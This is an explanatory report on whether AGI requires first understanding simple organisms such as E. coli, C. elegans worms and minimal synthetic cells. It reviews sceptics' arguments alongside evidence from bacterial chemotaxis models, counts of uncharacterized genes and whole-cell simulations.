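# Is understanding simple biological systems a prerequisite for building general AI?

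## What the claim says and what would make it true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Some definitions also require physical skill. Some people think AGI is distant, or that no computer program could ever achieve it, and one argument for these views starts from biology. Scientists have studied the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the millimetre-long roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and ants for decades, and they still have no full account of how any of them works. If scientists cannot fully explain a worm, the argument goes, engineers cannot expect to build something that thinks as well as a person.

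In this report, the prerequisite claim is that people must understand simple organisms mechanistically before they can build AGI. Mechanistic understanding means knowing which parts and interactions cause a behaviour, well enough to predict what changing a part would do. People mainly disagree about whether the gap in biological understanding matters for AI. The debate is hard to follow because people who cite the worm have had different machines in mind.

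### The worm, the brake and the ant

In *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), the neuroscientists Koch and Tononi doubted that modelling the brain would show anyone how to build a conscious machine within a few decades, though both had worked with detailed computer simulations of the cortex. They offered the worm *C. elegans* as a "sobering lesson". By 1986 scientists had mapped the complete wiring of its 302 nerve cells, including roughly 6,000 chemical synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal. More than twenty years later, nobody had a working model of how this nervous system functions. (Models have improved since, though a 2024 one covers only 136 of the 302 neurons, according to the newsletter post *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*.) A human brain has billions of neurons and a couple of hundred trillion synapses whose strengths constantly change, and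 Koch and Tononi saw no prospect of simulating one in the foreseeable future.

Their target was a machine with experiences, which they thought would need no language, memory or capacity for self-reflection. Such a machine might fall far short of AGI. Their proposed test was more demanding, since a machine would have to get the gist of any picture as well as a person does to count as conscious as a human. They also expected conscious machines to arrive eventually. They drew on the worm to advise starting with a simplified, mammal-like architecture and evolving it, instead of copying a brain. This advice comes right after the worm passage, and citing the passage as evidence against AGI means leaving it out.

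In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. The essay disputed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines would surpass all human capabilities by about 2045, and it identified software as the obstacle. Its central sentence, extracted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, begins, "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more they have to complicate their theories. In a passage about the brain, their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that its neural structure gets harder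 to understand as researchers learn more, since each closer look turns up more variation. They also argued that knowing a system's parts is not enough, because a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let anyone simulate its flight, an example repeated in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's essay into steps, which show where the argument depends on understanding the brain. The essay considers three routes to human-level software: developing a detailed science of the brain, duplicating brains, and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the science was too slow. They rejected duplication because even a good scan leaves open how the scanned parts behave, so copying a brain would still require a good deal of brain science. They objected to building from scratch because AI research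 was itself far from the goal and not speeding up, and they thought the complexity brake applied there too. This last objection is a forecast about the pace of AI research, so progress in AI can confirm or refute it without advances in biology. AI Impacts comments that the essay gives too little support to judge its claims about pace, because it describes progress only in qualitative terms.

Within days, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book whose title he was parodying and had cited only a 2001 essay. According to Innovation Toronto, Kurzweil later called objections like Allen's "scientist's pessimism", and Allen compared someone trying to engineer a brain to a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine. Neither remark does much to settle the question. A blogger, Cannon (2011), responded more directly in *The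 Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. He denied that the singularity requires understanding, arguing that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already partly answered this argument with their bird example. The remaining disagreement is over how much people must know about a system's parts before they can make a working copy.

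In *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, an interview for *The Atlantic*, Katz (2012) asked the linguist whether a wiring diagram is the right level at which to study a brain. Chomsky replied that researchers have the diagram for the worm *C. elegans* but still cannot predict what the animal will do, "maybe because you're looking in the wrong place." Following the cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel, he recommended first asking what tasks an ant performs, such as path integration, which means keeping a running record of direction and distance so as to know the way home. Only then should a researcher look for the machinery that computes it. Chomsky was advising neuroscientists on method, not setting a test for AI.

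Chomsky's remarks on AI come closer to the prerequisite claim. He had been sceptical of the early field because its goals required real understanding of systems that people barely understood, and applying a complicated machine to those systems would not produce that understanding. But he then turned to what should count as success. In his example, someone feeds endless video of the view from a window into the largest available computer and lets it find the statistical patterns. The computer would forecast what happens outside the window better than any physics department could, but nobody would have learned any physics. Chomsky allowed that this kind of work might yield effective engineering, but denied that it was science of the kind practised since Galileo. One can agree with him about the science and still expect the engineering to achieve a great deal.

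*Attention Ray Kurzweil*, a Big Think article for general readers, states most openly the idea that science must understand simple systems before complex ones. It says that scientists can tie some of the worm's reflexes to particular circuits, but that after at least ten years of simulation work they could not predict its actions. It argues that if they cannot do this with 302 neurons, there is little hope for 100 billion. Science, it says, "always has to start at the very simplest level and work its way up." Here too the machine is a simulated human brain, and the article concludes that mind uploading will not happen in the near future. It does not discuss other designs for AI.

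### The argument in three premises

The full argument takes something from each of these writers and goes further than most of them did:

1. Nobody understands simple organisms mechanistically.
2. General intelligence is more complex than those organisms.
3. Nobody can build a complex thing of a kind before someone understands the simpler things of that kind.

If all three hold, and if AGI and the worm are things of one kind, then AGI has to wait for the worm.

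The least disputed part of the claim is that simple organisms remain unexplained, at least if "understand" means a complete account. The essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* calls such an account unlikely in the foreseeable future, even for the simplest worm nervous system.

General intelligence looks obviously more complex than simple biological systems when we compare the numbers. The numbers here are rounded, except those for the worm and the minimal cell, a bacterium whose genome researchers have cut to little more than it needs to grow and divide.

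| System | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| JCVI-syn3A, a minimal cell | genes | 493 |
| *E. coli* (laboratory strain K-12) | protein-coding genes | about 4,300 |
| *C. elegans* (hermaphrodite) | neurons | 302 |
| Ant | neurons in the brain | order of 100,000, depending on species |
| Fruit fly | neurons in the brain | about 140,000 |
| Human | neurons in the brain | about 86 billion |

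Koch and Tononi's figure of "100 billion or so" neurons for the human brain was the usual round number in 2008, but later cell counts lowered it. The ant's figure is the least certain in the table. A human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons as the worm's nervous system. Genes and neurons are different units, so we can't use the table to rank a bacterium against a worm. The table also measures brains, while the premise is about general intelligence, and a machine that does more than an ant need not have a more intricate mechanism. It might consist of a few simple operations that a computer repeats an enormous number of times. A single bacterium, with thousands of kinds of molecule reacting at once, could be harder to explain than such a machine.

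The more serious problem is the phrase "of that kind", which can be read in at least three ways. If the kind is living things, the bacterium, the worm and the ant all belong to it, but AGI does not, since no common definition requires an AI system to grow, feed or reproduce. If the kind is nervous systems, the bacterium is excluded because it has no neurons, and AGI belongs only if its builders copy a brain. If the kind is anything that processes information and acts on the result, AGI belongs, as do the worm and the ant, but so do thermostats and chess programs, which engineers already understand well. On that reading, the field has already begun with simple cases that people understand, and a defender of the argument would have to explain why the simple cases must be biological. Perhaps organisms have something that general intelligence requires and that thermostats and chess programs lack,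 but that is a substantial further claim, and neuron counts don't support it.

The claim's other weak point is the word "before". Even if AGI and the worm are related, it does not follow that people must understand the worm before they can build AGI. The essay on brain-inspired AGI accepts that the worm will stay unexplained but denies that this makes AGI hard, and Koch and Tononi take a similar position in their plan to evolve a machine. Much depends on what "understand" and "build" mean, and people in the debate often use several related verbs interchangeably.

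### Five verbs and a loaf of bread

Take a sourdough loaf. What makes it rise is the starter, a culture of wild yeast and bacteria living in flour and water.

Someone who *understands* why dough rises knows that yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide and that gluten traps the gas, so they can say what will happen if the yeast dies or the flour has no gluten. *Predicting* the rise takes less knowledge, since a baker who has never heard of yeast can tell from habit that dough left near the stove will double by noon. *Simulating* the dough means running a computer model of it forward in time, with variables for yeast, sugar, gas and gluten. The model can be crude, and some of its numbers may be guesses.

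*Emulating* sets a higher standard than simulating. The model must reproduce one particular sourdough starter closely enough to respond to a cold night as that starter would. In the debate over AGI, the thing emulated is a particular nervous system, so an emulation of a worm is a simulation that behaves as that worm would. *Building* means making something that does the same job. A cook can raise a loaf with baking soda and buttermilk instead of yeast, without knowing anything about fermentation.

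In practice, it is possible to have one of these abilities without the others. Bakers raised bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Chomsky's computer at the window predicts without understanding. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere well but cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months away, so a failure to predict the worm would not by itself prove that nobody understands it. A perfect emulation of the starter could be as hard to understand as the starter itself, though much easier to experiment on.

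The early statements are about different problems. Koch and Tononi reported a failure to simulate, Chomsky reported a failure to predict, and Allen and Greaves were worried about understanding, whereas AGI is something people want to build. The failure to simulate the worm counts heavily against anyone who plans to reach AGI by emulating a human brain, because simulating the worm is the same task on a tiny scale. It counts for much less against someone who is trying to get the same result by a different mechanism, as baking soda does when it replaces yeast.

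### How strong a claim, and for what purpose

The prerequisite claim has three versions, which differ in strength. In the strongest, understanding simple organisms is logically necessary for building AGI. This version fails because natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Some theorists do argue that AGI faces obstacles in principle. Jaeger (2023), for example, contrasts algorithms with living systems, which manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals. But if the obstacle lies in what algorithms are, fully understanding *E. coli* would not remove it, so this type of argument competes with the prerequisite claim more than it supports it.

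A more moderate version says that understanding is necessary in practice, because human engineers with realistic time and computing power will not succeed by other routes, even if such routes exist. Allen and Greaves made this kind of argument about human cognition, and most of what is worth debating concerns this version. Establishing it requires ruling out every route that avoids the biology, including routes nobody has tried yet, while showing that one remains open is enough to refute it. The weakest version says only that knowledge of simple organisms would help. This is easy to believe, since an account of how an ant finds its way home might well be useful to a robot designer, but it gives no reason to expect that AGI must wait for such knowledge.

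How strong a claim a sceptic needs depends on what they use it for. To argue that engineers cannot build AGI until biologists fully understand the worm, a sceptic must show that this understanding is necessary, at least in practice. Many people who mention the worm probably mean something looser, that slow progress on it is a sign that AGI is far off. That argument doesn't require understanding the worm to be a prerequisite, because it uses the worm only to gauge how slowly people make headway with complicated systems. *Bioanchors 2* proposes a related gauge, based on making rather than understanding. It suggests thinking of AGI as being to human minds what a synthetic bacterium, made from scratch with all the abilities of a natural one, would be to natural bacteria. The essay calls this an intuition pump and warns that there need not be a deeply correct analogy for AGI. Such signs are fairly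 weak evidence, and direct observation of what AI systems can do may outweigh them.

The claim can also be read as a condition for building AGI safely. Someone might accept that engineers can build AGI without understanding it but argue that they should not, because only a person who knows how the parts produce the behaviour can reliably say what the system will do in untested situations. On this reading, the AI system is what researchers need to understand, and studying the worm is mainly practice. The results so far are discouraging, because researchers have had the complete wiring of the worm's 302 neurons for decades and still cannot fully explain its behaviour. But engineers can read and change every number in an artificial network, and biologists have never had that kind of access to a worm.

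## How well E. coli is understood

The first premise, that nobody understands simple organisms mechanistically, is easiest to test on *Escherichia coli*, which biologists have studied more closely than any other bacterium. *About the dark corners in the gene function space of Escherichia coli* (Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues, 2023) links 171,590 articles, as of June 2022, to genes of K-12, the standard laboratory strain. The knowledge in those articles is very uneven. Biologists can explain how the bacterium swims towards food, from the molecules to the movement, but they can say almost nothing about several hundred of its genes.

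### How the bacterium finds food

*E. coli* is about two micrometres long and swims with several helical filaments called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run of about a second. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, largely random direction. The cell can't steer, but it tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so it still moves towards richer patches of sugar or amino acids, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis.

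The chain of events starts at thousands of receptor proteins in the cell's membrane. One type of receptor, Tar, binds the amino acid aspartate. Inside the cell, the receptors connect to an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate groups to itself and passes them to a small protein, CheY. CheY with a phosphate diffuses across the cell and binds to the motors, making them more likely to turn clockwise and the cell more likely to tumble. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate, so the signal fades quickly unless CheA renews it. When aspartate binds to Tar, CheA slows down, so less CheY carries phosphate, the motors turn counterclockwise for longer, and the run continues. The whole response takes a few tenths of a second.

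With only these parts, a cell in a rich broth would hardly ever tumble and could not find anywhere richer. Two more enzymes prevent this. CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and CheB removes them. More methyl groups make CheA more active. When aspartate quiets CheA, CheB removes fewer methyl groups, so they build up until CheA is as active as before, even with the aspartate still there. This adaptation takes seconds after a small change and minutes after a large one. The methyl groups lag behind changes in aspartate, so they act as a short memory, and the tumbling rate depends on how the current concentration compares with that of the last few seconds.

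In 1997 the physicists Barkai and Leibler proposed an explanation for why CheA returns so exactly to its earlier activity. Suppose CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate r, and CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate b(A) that rises with the activity A. The number of methyl groups, m, then changes as

dm/dt = r − b(A)

and it stops changing only when b(A) = r. The aspartate concentration does not appear in that condition, so the activity has to settle at the same level however much aspartate there is. The model also makes a less obvious prediction. A cell with far too much CheR should tumble at a different resting rate and adapt at a different speed, but it should still adapt exactly. In 1999 Alon, Surette, Barkai and Leibler tested this with bacteria that made anything from half to about fifty times the usual amount of CheR. The resting rate and the speed varied a great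 deal, and the precision of the adaptation did not.

This is mechanistic understanding in the sense of the prerequisite claim, since the researchers predicted what would happen when they changed a part. They did this without knowing everything about the parts, and biologists still disagree about how the signal travels through a receptor to CheA at the level of atoms. Lopez and Erez (2026) point out in *Mathematical modeling and intuition in microbiology* that a model with two-state receptors and few other parameters captures much of the network's intricate behaviour.

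### Genes with no known function

The signalling chain uses only about a dozen kinds of protein, while EcoCyc's *Database Authors* page lists 4,313 protein-coding genes for K-12. *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes* (Ghatak, King and colleagues, 2019) combined four databases to count the genes that remain unexplained. A gene known to encode a protein that controls other genes still counted as unexplained unless biologists also knew which genes the protein controls and whether it switches them on or off. So did a gene that cells need in order to divide, if nobody knew why they need it. By this standard, 1,600 of 4,623 genes (34.6%) lacked experimental evidence of function, and the databases held no information at all on 111 of those.

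Ghatak and colleagues reviewed earlier counts from Hu and colleagues (2009), Kim and colleagues (2015), and COMBREX, a database of bacterial gene functions. The newest count is in *Revisiting the y-ome of Escherichia coli* (2024), by Moore, Caspi and colleagues, who work on EcoCyc, the main curated database for the species.

| Count | What the genes lack | Genes |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | a known pathway or a firm description (and the name begins with "y") | 1,431 of 4,225 |
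| Kim and colleagues | experimental support for a role in a biological process | about 2,000 |
| COMBREX | experimental proof of function | 1,804 of 4,182 |
| COMBREX | even a predicted function | 63 of 4,182 |
| Ghatak and colleagues | experimental evidence of a mechanism | 1,600 of 4,623 |
| Moore and colleagues | more than minimal information of any sort | 738 (15.5%) |

The difference of more than 800 genes between the last two rows comes largely from a new category, not from five years of discoveries. Moore and colleagues added "partially characterized", and about half of the 1,600 genes moved into it. EcoCyc puts a gene there if experiments have established what its protein does chemically or which process it serves, but not both. A gene also qualifies if its sequence merely resembles that of a better-known gene, so some genes in the category have no experimental evidence behind them.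 *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?*, a 2026 perspective article, still uses the older figure of about 1,600. The fairest summary is probably that about a third of the genes lack a full explanation, and that almost nothing is known about roughly a sixth.

Biologists are still discovering the functions of *E. coli* genes, a few at a time. EcoCyc's release notes for 2024 and 2025 record that *yhiN* encodes an enzyme that modifies the cell's protein-making machinery, and that the protein encoded by *ycgM* converts a form of a metabolite that otherwise blocks an important enzyme. Biologists also find earlier mistakes. They had classified the protein PdeI as an enzyme that breaks down a certain signalling molecule, but it turned out to make that molecule.

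Computers can speed up guesses about what proteins do, but someone still has to test those guesses. *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (2023) reports enzyme functions that a neural network predicted for 464 proteins from the list of 1,600. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked these predictions and found that many were implausible or already in the databases.

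Many E. coli genes are still not understood, partly because few people study them. Tantoso and colleagues found that 342 genes account for about 65% of the literature, while 2,366 genes, more than half the total, share less than 4%. At least 145 have no article of their own. The number of genes that appear in an article for the first time each year has fallen since about 2009, even as publication on well-studied genes has grown rapidly. The team attributes this to researchers avoiding risky projects. They estimate that a full list of gene functions is 25 to 30 years away if work on the neglected genes doesn't fall below its present level.

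Slow progress on simple organisms is weaker evidence that AGI is far off than it may seem, because part of the slowness comes from what scientists choose to study. But the difficulty of the problem may also play a part. Tantoso and colleagues allow that the genes nobody has mentioned may be the hardest ones. Many are difficult to study because they do little under ordinary laboratory conditions. Ghatak and colleagues found that the unexplained genes tend to be less active than the others across 78 conditions. *Comparative analysis of gene importance in Escherichia coli across growth conditions* found only 14 uncharacterized and 32 partially characterized genes among those that mattered for growth in all three media.

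None of this suggests that the missing functions involve some unknown kind of process. The science writer Zimmer (2005) made this point in *Ghosts in the E. coli machine*, when biologists could not explain about a quarter of the genome. He wrote that nobody concluded from the gap that tiny supernatural beings were steering the bacterium, and that researchers kept looking for mechanisms.

### A smaller cell

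In 2016, Hutchison and colleagues described JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with a synthetic genome of 473 genes. They did not know what 149 of the genes did, even though a minimal cell should be easier to understand than E. coli because its makers have removed the genes it can do without. For 84 of the 149, they could name a general class, such as a transporter with unknown cargo, but they could not do so for the other 65. Idle genes can't explain this result, because the team had kept almost no genes that the cell could lose and still grow well.

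Syn3.0 divided into cells of erratic shape and size, so the researchers put some genes back and got a sturdier version, JCVI-syn3A. Pelletier and colleagues (2021) then found that restoring seven of those genes was enough for normal division. Biologists already knew two of the seven as division genes. The other five encode four membrane proteins of unknown function and an enzyme with an unknown target. In 2022 Bianchi and colleagues estimated that about 90 of syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes had unclear functions. That is about 20%, down from just under a third for syn3.0. Researchers have simulated the whole cell despite this gap.

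The minimal cell supports the first premise, perhaps better than *E. coli* does, because the cell needs the genes that remain unexplained. But it is some evidence against the third premise, that people can't build a complex thing before they understand simpler ones, because Hutchison's team made a working genome without understanding about a third of its genes. The team was still far from designing an organism, since it started from a natural genome, cut it down by trial and error, and needed an existing cell to put it in.

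### Fixing a radio

Yuri Lazebnik, who studied how cells die, argued in a 2002 essay, *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, that biologists would not understand the cell even if they had a complete list of its parts. He imagined them trying to repair a broken transistor radio with their usual methods. They buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them and sort the components by shape and colour. Then they remove components one at a time and note which removals stop the music. Eventually they have a catalogue of every component and its connections. If a component has burnt out, they may be able to spot it and replace it. If the radio is silent because several components are badly tuned, they can't find the fault, since each component looks normal.

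An engineer could repair a radio because its circuit diagram gives quantities as well as connections, in a notation that all engineers read the same way. When Lazebnik wrote, biologists' diagrams mostly had arrows meaning "activates" or "inhibits", with no numbers. He thought biologists needed a more exact language to understand cells, and he expected them to adopt one, so his argument doesn't support the view that cells are too complicated to understand.

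A recent experiment that removed genes one at a time shows what he was worried about. *Complex interplay between gene deletions and the environment uncovers cellular roles* (Sondervorst, Nesporova and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 strains of *E. coli*, each missing one gene, in four growth media. It measured 96 features of each strain in each medium, such as cell width and the timing of division. In at least one medium, 758 strains differed clearly from normal cells in some feature, but only 195 did so in all four. With so many measurements, some strains will have crossed the threshold by chance, but the group's earlier feature-by-feature analysis also found that about 75% of the abnormalities depended on the nutrients. There is often no single answer to what a gene does, because the effect of losing it depends on the nutrients available to the cell.

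Systems biologists, who study how a cell's parts work together, were more hopeful. Uri Alon, one of the scientists behind the CheR experiment, argued in *Biological Networks: The Tinkerer as an Engineer* (2003) that evolved networks have much in common with engineered ones. They contain modules, tolerate variation in their components, and use the same few wiring patterns repeatedly. In one such pattern, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z needs both X and Y before it switches on. Z then responds to a lasting signal but not to a brief one, because Y takes time to build up. Alon's group confirmed this delay in the system *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. If a few patterns recur hundreds of times, working out one instance makes the others easier to understand.

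That answers Lazebnik's complaint for small circuits, and chemotaxis is probably the best example. His complaint still holds for the whole cell, where far more quantities could matter than anyone can measure. Lopez and Erez note that this is as true now as sixty years ago, despite much better instruments.

### Predicting a cell from a budget

Biologists can sometimes get round this by ignoring most of the cell. When *E. coli* grows quickly on sugar, it releases acetate, a fermentation product, even when oxygen is plentiful. This looks wasteful, since fully respiring the sugar would yield much more energy. In 2015 Basan and colleagues explained it with a model that, according to Lopez and Erez, considers only carbon balance, energy balance and how the cell divides its protein among tasks.

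Their main idea was that respiration is economical with sugar but expensive in protein, because it needs a lot of enzyme for each unit of energy per hour. Leaving the carbon balance aside, the argument fits into two equations. Let λ be the growth rate, and let F and R be the energy per hour from fermentation and respiration. The cell needs energy in proportion to its growth, so

F + R = cλ

where c is the energy cost of growth. Protein is limited too. If a unit of protein yields f units of energy per hour in fermentation and r in respiration, and growth itself takes up bλ of protein, then a fast-growing cell that uses its whole protein budget P satisfies

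F/f + R/r + bλ = P

Solving for F gives

F = [(b + c/r)λ − P] / (1/r − 1/f)

Because f is larger than r, the denominator is positive, so F is zero at the growth rate P/(b + c/r) and rises in a straight line above it. Below that rate, the cell can get all its energy from respiration and have protein to spare. The measurements fit this pattern. Acetate appears once the cells double faster than about every 55 minutes, then increases steadily with growth rate.

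The equations also predict that reducing the protein budget, P, moves the threshold to a slower growth rate without changing the slope of the line. Basan's group reduced P by making cells produce large amounts of a useless protein, and acetate appeared at slower growth rates, as predicted. They also measured enzyme amounts and confirmed that respiration requires more protein than fermentation.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the 1,600 unexplained genes do. The budget includes their proteins, but in groups too large for the individual genes to matter. Scientists call this coarse-graining, which means replacing fine detail with fewer, larger units that keep the behaviour of interest. Lopez and Erez compare it to describing a gas by its temperature and pressure without following every molecule. They also give an example that needed even less biology. In 1977 Engelbert Broda worked out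 from thermodynamics that microbes could live by reacting ammonium with nitrogen compounds without oxygen, almost twenty years before anyone had evidence of them.

Even for *E. coli*, scientists can use a budget model to predict the behavior of the whole cell without first explaining every part. They have to measure the model's constants, and it can't predict which mutation will make a cell resistant to an antibiotic.

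### What "complete" would mean

People who say that nobody fully understands a bacterium rarely say what full understanding would require. The least demanding standard is a catalogue of its parts. *The EcoCyc database (2025)* (Karp, Paley and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's long-term goal as listing every molecule in *E. coli* and its function. Biologists are well short of that goal, but they can tell how far they have to go.

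The definition of mechanistic understanding would set a tougher standard if it had to hold for every part of the cell. Biologists would have to predict the effect of any change in any environment. E. coli's 4,313 protein-coding genes form about 9.3 million pairs that could be deleted, and the experiments on growth media suggest that the effects will often differ between media. No list of results could cover every case, so biologists would need a model they trusted in untested conditions, and they have no such model of any cell.

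Engineers come close to meeting this standard for a simple radio, but not for a computer processor, even though they designed every part of it. In January 2018 security researchers disclosed Spectre, a way to steal data by exploiting the work that processors do in advance on instructions they may not need. Chips with this feature had been on sale for about two decades, and each part worked as its designers intended. The best candidate for meeting the standard may be seL4, the small core of an operating system. In 2009 Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as their specification says, but they had to assume that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

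The first premise is true if understanding has to be complete, but people don't completely understand most complicated machines either, and they built those anyway. If understanding one behaviour well is enough, chemotaxis is a counterexample. A sceptic can fairly reply that there is a standard in between, which is knowing what each part is for. The designers of a processor know this, even when they can't foresee everything the parts will do together. Biologists can't yet say what 738 of the genes in E. coli, the best-studied bacterium in the world, are for.

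## How whole-cell simulations work and what they reproduce

Biologists can now simulate the whole life of the minimal cell JCVI-syn3A on a computer, though they don't know what about a fifth of its protein-coding genes do. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, describe a simulation in which the cell grows, copies its chromosome and divides in two. It is a whole-cell model, a simulation built from known genes, molecules and reactions that aims to cover all the main processes of one cell. The team knew a great deal about most of the cell and found ways to manage without knowing the rest, so simulating a cell doesn't require understanding it completely.

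### Inside one simulated cell cycle

Syn3A has 493 genes on a circular chromosome of 543,379 base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. No single method of calculation suits everything that happens in the cell, so the team combined four. Plenty of Room's newsletter post *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* explains them for general readers.

For proteins and RNA, the computer divides the cell into a grid of cubes 10 nanometres wide and tracks each molecule as a separate particle. In every short time step, chance decides whether a particle moves into a neighbouring cube and whether it reacts with another particle it has met. If a molecule has diffusion coefficient D and the cubes have width h, it moves into each neighbouring cube at an average rate of

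D/h²

so a protein with D = 1 square micrometre per second would make about 10,000 moves a second in each direction. Chance matters because the cell may have only one or two copies of a messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene from which ribosomes make protein.

To decide when a gene produces a new messenger RNA, the team used a simpler method that counts molecules but ignores their positions. If n molecules can each react at rate k, the probability that one of them reacts in a brief interval Δt is about knΔt.

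Small molecules such as sugars and nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, are so numerous that random differences mostly average out. For these the team used ordinary differential equations, which treat amounts as smooth quantities. Each substance has an equation of the form

dx/dt = (rate of production) − (rate of use)

and the rates depend on how many copies of each enzyme the cell has at that moment. Much of the groundwork came from *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, which assembled a nearly complete network of the cell's reactions, 98% of them with support from gene annotation or experiment. The network was only moderately good at predicting which genes the cell can't lose. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with experimental results, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance.

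The chromosome is a chain of 54,338 beads, each standing for ten base pairs. A method called Brownian dynamics moves every bead a little way in the direction of the force on it and adds a random push, which stands for collisions with surrounding molecules:

Δx = (D/k_BT) F Δt + √(2DΔt) ξ

Here F is the force, k_BT is the thermal energy, and ξ is a random number that the computer draws each time. Two kinds of protein also act on the chain. SMC complexes grip the DNA and pull it into loops, and topoisomerases let one stretch of DNA pass through another. Without topoisomerases, the two copies would stay tangled.

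The membrane grows as the cell inserts lipids and proteins into it. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, 2026), a follow-up by three members of the team, gives the typical timings. The cell starts as a sphere with a radius of 200 nanometres and doubles its volume in about 65 minutes, when it is still a sphere but has a radius of 252 nanometres. Its surface has then grown by a factor of only about 1.59, whereas two daughters of the original size need twice the original surface. Over the next 40 minutes, the cell adds the missing membrane while its volume stays the same. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, so the cell has to change shape, first elongating and then forming a dumbbell. The team drew these later shapes as overlapping spheres to match microscope images. The model has no working version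 of the protein ring that helps real cells divide.

The four calculations depend on one another, so they regularly exchange results. If the simulated cell makes more of an enzyme that produces nucleotides, the particle simulation passes the new count to the metabolic equations, the supply of nucleotides rises, and the cell can copy its DNA faster. The new DNA changes where genes lie in the grid, and so where new messenger RNA appears. Lipids from metabolism also enlarge the membrane, which gives the two chromosomes room to separate. The chromosome simulation runs every four seconds of cell time.

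Simulating the chromosome nearly doubled the running time until Maytin gave it its own graphics processing unit (GPU) and ran everything else on a second one. *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, 2026) reports that the team simulated 50 cells, each using two GPUs for four to six days, for a total of 15,000 GPU-hours. The simulation therefore runs roughly 55 to 80 times slower than the cell. It would be far slower if it followed every atom. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) presents a much finer model of syn3A, but that model is a starting point for simulating the cell's motion, not a simulation of a full cell cycle.

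### What went in and what came out

In the university news release *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, Yates (2026) reports that the simulated cells' average time to grow and divide was within two minutes of the 105 minutes that real cells take. The group's earlier model, which treated the cell as a well-stirred mixture, gave 97 minutes. How strongly the new agreement supports the model depends on which measurements the team used to build it.

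| Data | Use in the model |
|---|---|
| Amounts of proteins, metabolites and lipids in real cells | the simulated cell's starting contents |
| Reaction rates, some from other bacteria | inputs |
| Speed of DNA copying in related bacteria (100 base pairs a second) | input |
| Fluorescence images of growing and dividing cells | guided growth and shape, and served as a check |
| DNA sequencing, which shows how far copying has got | guided the model and tested it |
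| Doubling time, messenger RNA half-lives, protein distributions, ribosome counts | comparison with the results |

Even the results in the last row weren't blind tests. Yates writes that the team repeatedly used experimental results to guide the simulation and refined it as they went, so the 105 minutes was a known target. Some of the agreement also follows almost directly from the inputs. Two copying machines start from the same point on the circular chromosome, and each copies half of it. At 100 base pairs a second, that takes 45 minutes, and the model's figure is about 46. This match is only a modest test of whether the simulated metabolism could supply nucleotides quickly enough.

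Sequencing gives a less direct check. In a growing population, DNA near the starting point of copying (the origin) is more common than DNA near the end (the terminus), because many cells are partway through. In the model's typical cycle, a cell has one origin for 5 minutes and two for the other 100, and it has one terminus for 50 minutes and two for the other 55. If cells of every age are equally common, the ratio is

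(5 + 2 × 100) / (50 + 2 × 55) = 205/160 = 1.28

and the measured ratio is about 1.2. In a culture that keeps doubling, though, newborn cells outnumber those about to divide, and allowing for this raises the model's ratio to about 1.35. That is still fairly close, but less impressive. An earlier model from the group had predicted cells that start a second round of copying before finishing the first, with more than two origins per terminus. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* says that measurements with another technique detected such states. It isn't obvious that both results can be typical of syn3A.

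The half-lives of messenger RNA are probably better evidence, since they emerge from many simulated encounters between the RNA and the machinery that destroys it. The model gives a range of outcomes as well as an average. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* explains that when the cell divides, each molecule ends up in one daughter or the other more or less at random. If a cell has n copies of a protein, each daughter gets n/2 on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. That is 50 give or take 5 for 100 copies, but 2 give or take 1 for 4 copies, so daughters can differ a lot in their rarer proteins.

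The model leaves out some known processes because the work is unfinished. Real ribosomes often queue along the same messenger RNA, but the model doesn't allow this, so it makes slightly too little of some large proteins. Other gaps exist because biologists don't know enough to fill them. *'Virtual cell' captures most-basic process of life*, a news summary reposted by CLÉiRIGh (2026), mentions that the team used placeholders for some genes with unknown functions. The simulated cell expresses all 493 genes, so it uses resources to make the proteins these genes encode, but those proteins can't do whatever they do in a real cell.

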